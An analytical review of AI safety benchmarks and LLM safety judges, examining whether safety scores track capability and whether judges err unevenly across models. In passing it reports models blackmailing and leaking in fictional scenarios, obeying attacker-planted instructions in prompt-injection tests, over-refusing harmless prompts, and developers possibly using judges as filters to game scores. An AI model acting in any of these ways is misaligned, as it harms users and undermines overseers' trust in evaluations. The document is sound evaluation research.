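In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, five independent researchers (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agent-safety scores follow ability. They ran AgentHarm, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, with the benchmarks' official scorers, on up to 22 models released by nine developers in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to support a conclusion.

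Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging each model's standardised results on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They compared this average with three kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks: success at ordinary retail tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safety under three published jailbreak attacks. In July 2026 they repeated the fictional-scenario and jailbreak tests on a larger panel that included newer models.

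| Behaviour | Correlation with ability, 2024–25 models | Correlation with ability, larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Success at retail tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Safety under jailbreak attacks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation with task success is fairly strong evidence (p = 0.005), but the safety estimates are much less precise. For blackmail and leaks, the 95% intervals run from −0.85 to +0.09 on the first panel and from −0.54 to +0.22 on the larger one. For jailbreak safety on the larger panel, the interval is +0.03 to +0.60. The apparent shifts between panels could also be due to chance, since the intervals for both changes include zero.

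The first panel does show that ability relates differently to task success and to safety. More able models succeeded more often and, if anything, were more prone to blackmail and leaks. Across the 20 models with both results, ability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was 1.00 lower than its correlation with task success, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48.

Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned the later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all of this exploratory. They also give a good reason to distrust small panels. They had found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm safety and one R-Judge measure in seven models, but the correlation went from −0.64 to +0.02 when they used 18. When they drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

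The audit's AgentHarm safety score is 1 minus the harm score. It excludes the refusal judge's verdict, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails every check gets the same perfect mark as one that declines. This could favor weak models, but across the 18 models in the audit's main table, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is only about +0.1. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest safety score, 0.89, and got 30.4% on GPQA, where guessing would give about 25%. Mistral Nemo got a similar 28.0% on GPQA, but its safety score of 0.35 is among the lowest.

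So low ability does not by itself produce a high safety score, even under a rule that rewards failure. A model's willingness to comply seems to matter more. After adjusting for ability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak safety (19 models, interval +0.17 to +0.97). When they replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate, which ignores competence, the correlation was +0.67. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Unfavourable assumptions about two models without usable AgentHarm results would also widen the interval to include zero.

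The rule can still mislead about particular pairs of models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.78 and its successor of the same size, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.39, with similar GPQA results. The safety score alone can't show whether the newer model is more willing to do harm or just better at calling tools.

### Outputs that nobody could score

Weak models caused a different problem on InjecAgent, whose scorer needs output in a valid form. The share of valid outputs among 300 test items ranged from 38.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for o3-mini. More able models tended to produce more valid outputs (a correlation of +0.55 across 21 models), so the invalid outputs were not randomly distributed across models.

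For their main score, Wang and colleagues used only the valid outputs. They then bounded each result by treating all of a model's invalid outputs first as successful attacks and then as safe:

| Model | Valid outputs | Safety, valid outputs only | Invalid counted as attacks | Invalid counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 74.7% | 33.9% | 25.3% | 50.7% |
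| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.3% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

The small Llama and the large one are level when only valid outputs are scored. If invalid outputs count as safe, the small model leads by almost 32 points, and if they count as attacks, it trails by 14. This scoring choice made little difference to the audit's conclusions, which rest on correlations across about 20 models, but it determines which of these two models scores as safer.

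### Artefact or real effect?

A correlation between ability and a safety score can be an artefact of scoring, where more and less able models get different scores for equally safe behaviour. The second part of the Brier score has this effect, as does AgentHarm's treatment of failed attempts if safety is defined by willingness to attempt harmful tasks. But ability can also change the behaviour itself. A more able model might be better at detecting and refusing disguised requests, or at identifying blackmail as a way to reach its goal. Evaluators would see the safety score change with ability in either case.

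Differences in training also confound comparisons across model size. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared five open models and found that the largest (70 billion parameters) complied least with harmful requests and the smallest (12 billion) complied most. This is consistent with size improving safety, but different developers trained the models differently, and the paper does not attribute the result to size.

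Wang and colleagues therefore also compared models from the same developer. They found that avoiding blackmail and leaks correlated with ability at +0.71 for Anthropic models and +0.59 for OpenAI models, but at −0.90 for Qwen models and −1.00 for Mistral models. Each correlation is based on only four to eight models. Still, if ability had one fixed effect on this behaviour, the signs should not vary so much between developers. Models with similar capability scores also behaved very differently: o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%.

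Other recent results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Using the same rating, *HarmProfile* (2026) found that more able models covered a wider range of harmful content (r = 0.55, p = 0.018), while the link with how harmful the content was could easily be chance (r = 0.35, p = 0.149). *HarmProfile* takes this as a sign of growing danger, but a judge that gave higher marks to detailed writing could produce a similar pattern. The LMArena rating is also a debatable measure of ability, and Ren and colleagues classed it as an alignment benchmark. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on the average harm rating, where higher is safer.

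A more informative test is to keep the models' outputs and change the scoring rule. Doing this for calibration removed most of the correlation, so most of it was an artefact of the scoring rule. The evidence from R-Judge is less clear. Its headline score had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, compared with only +0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe. But the headline score also rewards spotting unsafe records, a real skill that more able models may well be better at. The headline score is also flawed because a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models tested.

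The distinction between a real effect and an artefact matters a great deal to someone choosing between a small model and a large one today, because only a real effect is a reason to prefer one of them. Ren and colleagues could reply that it hardly matters for their purpose, because if ability really makes models safer in some respect, the next large model will bring that improvement anyway, and safety researchers should work on something else.

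### The trouble with scoring refusals alone

Counting only refusals, the obvious way to take ability out of a safety score, makes every other response count as compliance, even a string of random words. A weak model that didn't understand the request would therefore look willing to help.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) provides some evidence that this affects results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models of different sizes on ordinary instructions and scored their answers after each pass through the data. One judge labelled harm and another labelled refusal or compliance. The two measures agreed less for smaller models, and for the 1-billion-parameter model they often moved in opposite directions. Between the first pass and the fifth, its harmful answers became rarer while compliance rose overall, so training appeared to make the model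 safer by the harm labels but less safe by the refusal labels. The researchers speculate that small models' less coherent answers may have affected the judges.

Counting refusals also rewards a model that refuses too much. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku came second on AgentHarm safety and refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Across 17 models, though, AgentHarm safety had almost no correlation with refusing such prompts.

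Defenders of separate scores can reply that gibberish shows neither willingness nor refusal and should get its own label. That seems right, but evaluators must then decide how to count outputs with that label in the comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B on InjecAgent, 184 of the 300 outputs were invalid.

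## The dispute over whether judge scores can compare different models

Evaluators usually have one judge apply the same definition of harm to every target model's answers. Beyer and colleagues doubt that this makes the scores comparable, because a judge may be accurate on one model's answers and unreliable on another's. Benchmark builders tend to reply that a fixed, well-tested judge is fair enough, at least when the gap between two models is large.

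Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing unsafe rates: both rates must estimate the same quantity, and both measurements must be valid. A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. In a similar mistake, one paper on attacks in effect counted its own attack as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, but allowed a rival attack only one answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time.

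Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any attack, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer passed. A keyword search gave a success rate of 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions 50%. A rough check by hand gave 42%. With one answer per request, all three automated methods had given 0%. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

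Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of one model's harmless answers and 3% of a clumsier model's, and that these mistakes are independent. If each model gives 100 harmless answers to each request, and one flagged answer is enough to count as a success, the evaluators would count 63% of requests as successes against the first model and 95% against the second.

### When judge error preserves the order

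Even with one answer per prompt, the second condition can fail. The formula for the measured rate $m$, with $\alpha$ again for a model's true unsafe rate, $s$ for the judge's sensitivity and $p$ for its false-positive rate, can be rearranged as

$$m = p + (s-p)\,\alpha$$

If the judge has the same $s$ and $p$ on two models, the difference between their measured rates is

$$m_1 - m_2 = (s-p)(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)$$

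A judge that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model and $s$ is greater than $p$, meaning that it is more likely to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one. The less safe model then gets the higher measured rate, although the measured gap is smaller than the true one. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a true gap of 20 percentage points is measured as 17.

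Differential error removes that guarantee. Here are a newer and an older model that both give truly unsafe answers to 20% of prompts:

| Model | True unsafe rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 20% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Older, if the judge misses clumsy harmful answers | 20% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 16% |
| Older, if the judge flags clumsy harmless answers | 20% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 34% |

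The older model looks safer than the newer one in the second row and much less safe in the third, although its behaviour has not changed.

Differential error can also reverse a real difference. With the error rates in the second row, the older model's measured rate would stay below the newer model's 22% until it gave unsafe answers to almost 31% of prompts. With the error rates in the third row, the older model would look safer than the newer one only if its true rate were below 3%.

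The formula also shows when a gap is too large for judge error to explain. If two models have the same true rate $\alpha$, their measured rates differ by

$$\alpha\,\Delta s + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta p$$

where $\Delta s$ and $\Delta p$ are the differences in the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate between the two models. This is a weighted average, so it can't be bigger than the larger of the two differences. Suppose the judge's sensitivity never differs between models by more than 0.30, and its false-positive rate never by more than 0.15. Then any measured gap above 30 points means, sampling noise aside, that the model with the higher rate really is less safe. A gap of 6 points, like the one between 22% and 16%, could be entirely due to the judge.

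Defenders of judge scores are therefore right about large gaps, provided that someone has some idea of how unequal the judge's errors can be.

### Do judges err unevenly?

Developers usually test a judge on answers from a particular set of models, and other people later apply it to models that write differently. Beyer and colleagues argue that attacks and defences can push a model's answers far outside the judge's training data. They cite a finding that judges give more false positives on models protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of answering safely. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook these safe answers for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

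A judge can have high average agreement with human labels, like the HarmBench classifier's 93%, and still be much less accurate on some models' answers than on others'. For example, if a validation set contained equal numbers of answers from ten models, a judge that was right on 97% of the answers from nine models and 57% of those from the tenth would average 93%.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their classifier on answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on answers to a different harmful request. Many older judges did badly on these tests. But none of the tests included garbled attempts to answer the actual request, which a weak model is likely to produce.

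Nguyen and colleagues note that accuracy checks on StrongREJECT's original judge don't establish the accuracy of another model following the same instructions, such as their own Qwen3 judge.

In the largest comparison of judges, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored all 5,269,564 answers with both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's small trained judge. Unsafe rates were higher with the HarmBench classifier, as they expected from its looser definition of success. But the gap between the two judges depended on the target model and reached 24 percentage points. It varied substantially even among four models derived from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

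Beyer and colleagues call this model-specific bias, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks because they had no human labels for these answers and couldn't tell which judge was wrong. The judges also use different definitions of success, so both could be correct by their own definitions about a model that often gives vague answers.

The gap between two judges' scores can also vary across models without any differential error. Suppose judge A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on every model, while judge B has 0.70 and 0.02. If 5% of a model's answers are harmful, the judges flag 9.5% and 5.4% of its answers, a gap of about 4 points. If 80% are harmful, they flag 77% and 56.4%, a gap of almost 21 points. The judges disagree more about less safe models because those models give more harmful answers for judge B to miss.

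Beyer and colleagues have a smaller case study that is more convincing because it includes human labels. They returned to published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. They estimated the automated results by counting pixels on a chart, and compared them with a human check in the same paper's appendix. As unsafe rates, the figures are:

| Who judged | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gap | p-value |
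|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 12.5% | 21.1% | 8.6 points | about 0.004 |
| People | 8% | 10% | 2 points | about 0.38 |

Equal error rates on both models can only shrink the gap between their scores, so they could not have turned 2 points into almost 9. Unless chance played a large part, the judge must have made more mistakes on Claude's answers than on o1's. The models ranked in the same order with human labels, but the difference that had looked highly significant with the judge's scores was no longer significant.

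This is good evidence that a judge's error rate can differ between models, but not that fluency causes the difference. Both models write fluently, so something else about their answers must have misled the judge. Audits that compare judges' scores with human labels on answers from smaller and older models could test whether judges do worse on clumsy writing.

### The case for one frozen judge

Benchmark builders favour standard judges because past evaluations were inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. With the keyword searches then in use, changing how much text the target model was allowed to write could change the unsafe rate by up to 30 points. HarmBench fixed the length of the answers and applied one set of judging rules to 33 models and defences. Using the same judge throughout, even an imperfect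 one, at least removes differences caused by changing judges.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops benchmarks with companies and universities. Several language models judge each answer together, and MLCommons tuned some of them on answers that three people had labelled by majority vote. It argues that their task is easier than judging safety in general because they only see answers to a known set of prompts. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses as judges so that developers can't use them as filters to get a perfect score.

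*AILuminate* is open about the judges' errors. MLCommons designed them to miss as little harm as possible, so they often flag harmless answers, and judge error is the largest source of uncertainty it has observed. Its main defence is its grading scale, which depends on the ratio between a model's unsafe rate and that of a reference system:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Unsafe rate of 0.1% or less |
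| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. It argues that the judges' bias also affects the reference, so the bias has much less effect on grades.

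The formula only partly supports this. Equal error rates preserve the order of the models, but dividing one measured rate by another doesn't cancel the false positives, which add roughly the same amount to both rates and so pull the ratio towards 1. MLCommons reports error rates of 17.1% "false safe" and 29.7% "false unsafe" for the judge in version 0.5 of its newer jailbreak benchmark. If these are shares of the truly unsafe and truly safe answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.829 and a false-positive rate of 0.297. The measured unsafe rate would then be 30.8% for a reference that is truly unsafe 2% of the time, and 34.0% for a model that is truly unsafe 8% of the time. The model would be graded "Good" on the measured ratio of 1.10, but "Poor" on the true ratio of 4.

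With that reference and those error rates, no model could get "Poor". Even one that answered every prompt harmfully would measure 82.9%, or 2.7 times the reference. The published rates may not hold for the full mix of answers in the benchmark, so the scores could be much less compressed than this. *AILuminate* warns that a model's margin of error can span several grades.

The choice of reference also matters for comparisons by size, because the reference is always a fairly small model. If the judges miss some of the harm in small models' writing, the reference will look too safe and larger models will get worse ratios than they should. In the example of the newer and older models, the true ratio is 1, but using the older model as the reference would give the newer one a ratio of 22/16, or about 1.4, which is close to the limit for "Good".

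MLCommons still publishes version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, while its jailbreak benchmark remains a draft that does not name the models. The draft measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack, using the same judge to score answers before and during the attack. Because this measure is a difference rather than a ratio, the judge's false positives cancel if the attack leaves its error rates unchanged. That is a strong assumption, since attacks often change how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues also found that the gap between the two judges they compared varied by attack, reaching 25 points.

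Some of the best evidence for the defenders comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper is mostly a warning about judge scores. They tested three models on 50 requests with eight attacks and scored the results in three very different ways. Averaging their published rates over the attacks gives:

| Scoring procedure | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for refusals | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
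| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 judge with StrongREJECT's instructions | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

The ranking of attacks changed with the scoring procedure. A translation-based attack ranked first under the keyword search, at 96.0%, and last under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers to it, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English. But the three models ranked in the same order under every procedure. The Qwen3 judge put Vicuna 37 points above Llama 2. If the two models were equally safe, the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate would have to differ between them by at least 37 points to produce that gap.

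The small gaps, such as the 3 points between Llama 2 and Qwen3 under the classifier, are less reassuring. For one automated attack, the classifier rated Llama 2 the most vulnerable of the three models, at 60%, while the Qwen3 judge rated it the least vulnerable, at 8%. The three models are also almost the same size, so their stable order is weak evidence about comparisons between small and large models. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of the differences are statistically significant.

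Beyer and colleagues also describe a practical argument for using judges, though they disagree with much of it. Language is ambiguous, people can't label millions of answers, and researchers keep improving the judges. Image generation advanced quickly even though its standard metrics often disagreed with human perception. This is a good reason to keep using judges, but a field can progress even when its metrics are too crude to distinguish two similar models.

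### Rewording the judge's instructions

The judge's instructions must be frozen along with the model. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested what happens to verdicts when the written safety policy changes but the answers don't. They had four small commercial models judge records of AI agents' behaviour, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked that each rewording kept the same rules, exceptions and thresholds. The researchers also ran the original instructions three times to subtract verdict changes due to chance.

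These harmless rewordings changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts beyond chance, depending on the judge, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant. Restructuring the policy's sentences had the largest single effect, changing 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond chance. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Some of the changed verdicts were on cases with clear human labels. Overall, the verdicts of a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not change more often than expected by chance.

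Weng and colleagues compared the safety scores of individual items under the original and reworded policies. The rank correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across the four main judges, but 2.9% to 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail.

The study's correlations test whether verdicts on individual records of behaviour are stable. The study didn't calculate a score for each target model, so it didn't test whether the ranking of models is stable. If the changed verdicts were spread evenly across models, the ranking might hardly move, but if they fell mostly on one model's answers, a change of a few points could reverse a close comparison.

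Deliberate changes to the policy have a much larger effect. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, the four judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A developer that loosened its judge's instructions between two releases could report a large safety improvement even if both models behaved identically. To compare the two generations, it would have to rescore the old model's answers under the new instructions.

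## Do judges make more mistakes on smaller and older models?

Even with one judge and one set of instructions, a comparison between two models is unfair if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers. Researchers have looked for such mistakes by rewording answers without changing their content, and by comparing judges' labels with human labels on answers from different models. Rewording controls more tightly for content, but only the comparison with human labels tests judges on answers as small models write them.

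### Same content, different wording

Eiras and colleagues started with 100 answers, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. A language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were. Four openly available judges then scored every version. Bullet points made little difference, while the story style had the largest effect:

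| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Suppose two models each give truly unsafe answers to 20% of prompts, the first in the original style and the second in story form. With these error rates, the HarmBench classifier would measure unsafe rates of about 35% for the first model and 24% for the second, so the second would look safer. Llama Guard would measure about 29% and 34%, so the second would look less safe. The HarmBench classifier caught 12 fewer of the 50 harmful answers when they were in story form, which is a large drop. Llama Guard's error counts changed by only one harmful answer and three harmless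 ones, which could easily be chance.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 judges from five model families which of two answers was safer, and allowed ties. In their first test, the two answers were identical except for an edit to one, such as an apology at the start. They subtracted the unedited answer's win percentage from the edited answer's, so 0 means no preference and 100 means the judge always called the edited answer safer. Adding an apology produced scores of 97 for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o, but −49 for Command R, which seemed to penalize apologies.

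The effects were smaller in the second test, which was closer to a real comparison. It took answers from two different models, edited all of one model's answers, and measured how much that model's share of wins changed. Adding apologies changed it by at most 15 percentage points. Longer wording with the same meaning changed it by less than 2.5 points for every judge, which suggests that wordiness alone won't distort a safety comparison much. But Command R wrote the longer versions, so the results are less reliable when the judge is Command R or the larger model in its family. Swapping the order of the answers had the largest effect, at up to 29 points, but order can't matter when a benchmark has its judge score one answer at a time.

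Smaller changes of tone can also affect a judge's safety label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, then rewrote each answer in ten ways, for example more formally or more briefly. Four of six judges gave the different versions of an answer the same label about 98% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

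The 98% agreement is weak evidence of consistency, because a judge that labels nearly everything safe will usually give the same verdict on every version of an answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement, and it ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 across the six judges. But some of the rewrites made the advice more confident or more hedged, which arguably changed its substance, and nobody labelled the answers by hand.

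All these edits leave the text fluent. A story is as well formed as a news item, and none of the three studies added the broken grammar or incoherence of a weak model's answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested machine translations, which may read less naturally. In one case, the Gemini judge called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too. The same paper cites earlier work in which judges recognised toxic text inconsistently across dialects. This is closer to the problem of clumsy writing, but dialects differ from garbled answers because they follow their own grammar.

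### An audit of four models with human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests the question more directly because it compares judges with people on answers from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The researchers sent the models 100 HarmBench requests, both plainly and with four attacks. People rated answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

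The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed on whether the answer was harmful in 95% of them. The paper has careless errors in its figures. It gives the total as 6,442 in one place, and it says 78% of the answers were harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what its own counts show (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless).

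The researchers tested the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from each combination of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

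Averaged over judges and attacks, the smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge than the larger models'. Across all possible cut-offs between safe and unsafe, the judges still tended to separate harmful from harmless answers better for Qwen3 32B than for Llama 3.1 8B, so a badly chosen cut-off doesn't fully explain the difference. But the audit covered only four models, and only the two Gemmas come from the same family and release. It also didn't rate fluency, so its results don't show whether clumsy writing made the smaller models' answers harder to judge.

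### What the labellers never saw

The audit is less representative than its size suggests, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's small trained judge had already scored above 0.5. This filter was meant to keep labellers from spending most of their time on obvious refusals, since most attempts fail and one attack makes up to 10,000 per request.

This filter makes the judges' task unusually hard, because one judge had already misclassified every harmless answer in the sample and other judges are likely to misclassify many of the same answers. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to these hard cases, not to everything a benchmark scores. In the experiment by Eiras and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier was right about 83% of the time on the original 100 answers.

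The filter also leaves out the answers most useful for studying the effect of fluency. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague and unconvincing answers, so the filter would have removed many of the small models' garbled attempts before anyone labelled them. The audit can't show how often judges miss harm in such text. The small models' answers that passed the filter were probably among their better-written ones, so the gap between small and large models could be wider than the audit found.

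The human labels also reflect one side of the dispute over answer quality. People rated whether the model complied, so faulty code and unworkable instructions still counted as harmful. Souly and colleagues might say that a judge was right not to mark some of these answers as harmful.

Even a firm result on accuracy would not show which way the scores move. On a balanced set, accuracy is

$$\frac{s + (1-p)}{2}$$

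with $s$ and $p$ again for the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Suppose accuracy is 3 points lower on a small model than on a large one, and that 20% of each model's answers are truly unsafe. If the judge misses more harm, its sensitivity must be 6 points lower, and the small model's measured unsafe rate will be 1.2 points lower than the large model's. If the judge instead wrongly flags more harmless answers, its false-positive rate must be 6 points higher, and the small model's measured rate will be 4.8 points higher. Extra false positives matter more here because most of the answers are safe.

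### Correcting for precision

The audit corrected attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that relies on many attempts from most successful to least successful.

The same correction can help in comparisons between models, but it fixes only half of the problem. If $\alpha$ is the true unsafe rate and $m$ the measured one, precision is $s\alpha/m$. Multiplying it by $m$ leaves $s\alpha$, which no longer contains the false positives but is still too low if the judge misses harmful answers. Here is what it does to the earlier example of a newer and an older model that both have a true unsafe rate of 20%:

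| Model | Measured rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 22% | 82% | 18% |
| Older, if the judge misses clumsy harmful answers | 16% | 75% | 12% |
| Older, if the judge flags clumsy harmless answers | 34% | 53% | 18% |

The correction gives the two models equal scores when the judge flags clumsy writing too often, but the older model still looks safer than it is if the judge misses harm in clumsy writing. To fix that, people would have to label some of the answers the judge passed as safe, which the audit's labellers never saw.

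Precision also changes with the true unsafe rate, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Evaluators who estimate precision on a large model and apply it to a small one may therefore add a new error.

### Some models' scores depend more on the judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can also affect some models' scores much more than others'. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models answer each of HarmBench's 400 standard prompts once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

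| Target model | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Zhang varied whether the judge broke an answer into separate claims and whether the instructions gave it an expert persona. Neither choice mattered as much as the surface wording. The strictest versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a milder one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". Other words differed too, so the job title may not explain the difference in strictness.

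DeepSeek V3 had the highest unsafe rate under all 12 versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or joint lowest. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were in between, and which one looked safer depended on the version. This fits the earlier conclusion that large gaps between models are more likely than small ones to remain when the judge changes.

As with the two judges that Beyer and colleagues compared, the unequal swings don't prove that the judge was less accurate on some models. Borderline answers seem to explain much of Zhang's result. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of the benchmark, and the unsafe rate on them moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Answers to these prompts can be borderline because it isn't obvious whether a paraphrase of a protected text should count as harmful.

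Comparisons by size are especially vulnerable to this because copyright was also the only category in which Mazeika and colleagues found higher unsafe rates for the largest models. If evaluators used a language-model judge for the same prompts instead of checking for reproduced text, rewording the judge's instructions could change how unsafe rates vary with model size. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody knows which of the 12 versions was most accurate.

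### Would a bigger judge or a jury help?

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, larger judges usually agreed better with people, although overall agreement was only 62–71% for the 11 judges. But the larger judges weren't reliably harder to mislead. Adding apologies to one model's answers swayed the smaller judge more in four of the five judge families. For example, the apologies changed that model's share of wins by 12 points with Llama 3 8B as the judge and by 6 points with Llama 3 70B. In three families, however, the order of the answers affected the smaller judge less.

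Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges decide by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because two of them had opposite biases about order, which could cancel out. The jury was less sensitive to the edits than most single judges, but apologies and order still influenced it. It agreed with people 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge.

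Voting can't remove a mistake that most of the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously about the answers to some requests and were consistently wrong. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, a judge's accuracy dropped sharply, to 17% for one judge. If the judges' mistakes were independent, accuracy would have been about the same on these answers as on any others.

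Jurors may also disagree about what safety means. The judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested agreed fairly well about answers to requests on violence and similar subjects, with an alpha of 0.60 in English. On advice and decisions in areas such as finance, their alpha was −0.04. One reason was that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. A majority vote would overrule Claude Haiku 4.5 without showing that it had made a mistake.

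A jury is most useful when its members have different weaknesses. Judges that have all learned from fluent text may well have the same trouble with garbled answers, in which case voting would do little to improve a comparison between small and large models.

### Old judges and new models

Many evaluators use a judge trained on the answers of a particular set of models, so the judge's age matters as well as the target model's. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many fields. They had an answer key, so they could tell for certain when a judge was wrong, but they didn't test safety.

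The researchers sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On the mathematics problems, the weak models got 17–26% of their answers right, and the strong models got 42–50%. Size did not fully determine the group, since Qwen2 7B was in the weak group and its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, was in the strong one. The researchers then trained judges on answers from one group or the other. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model.

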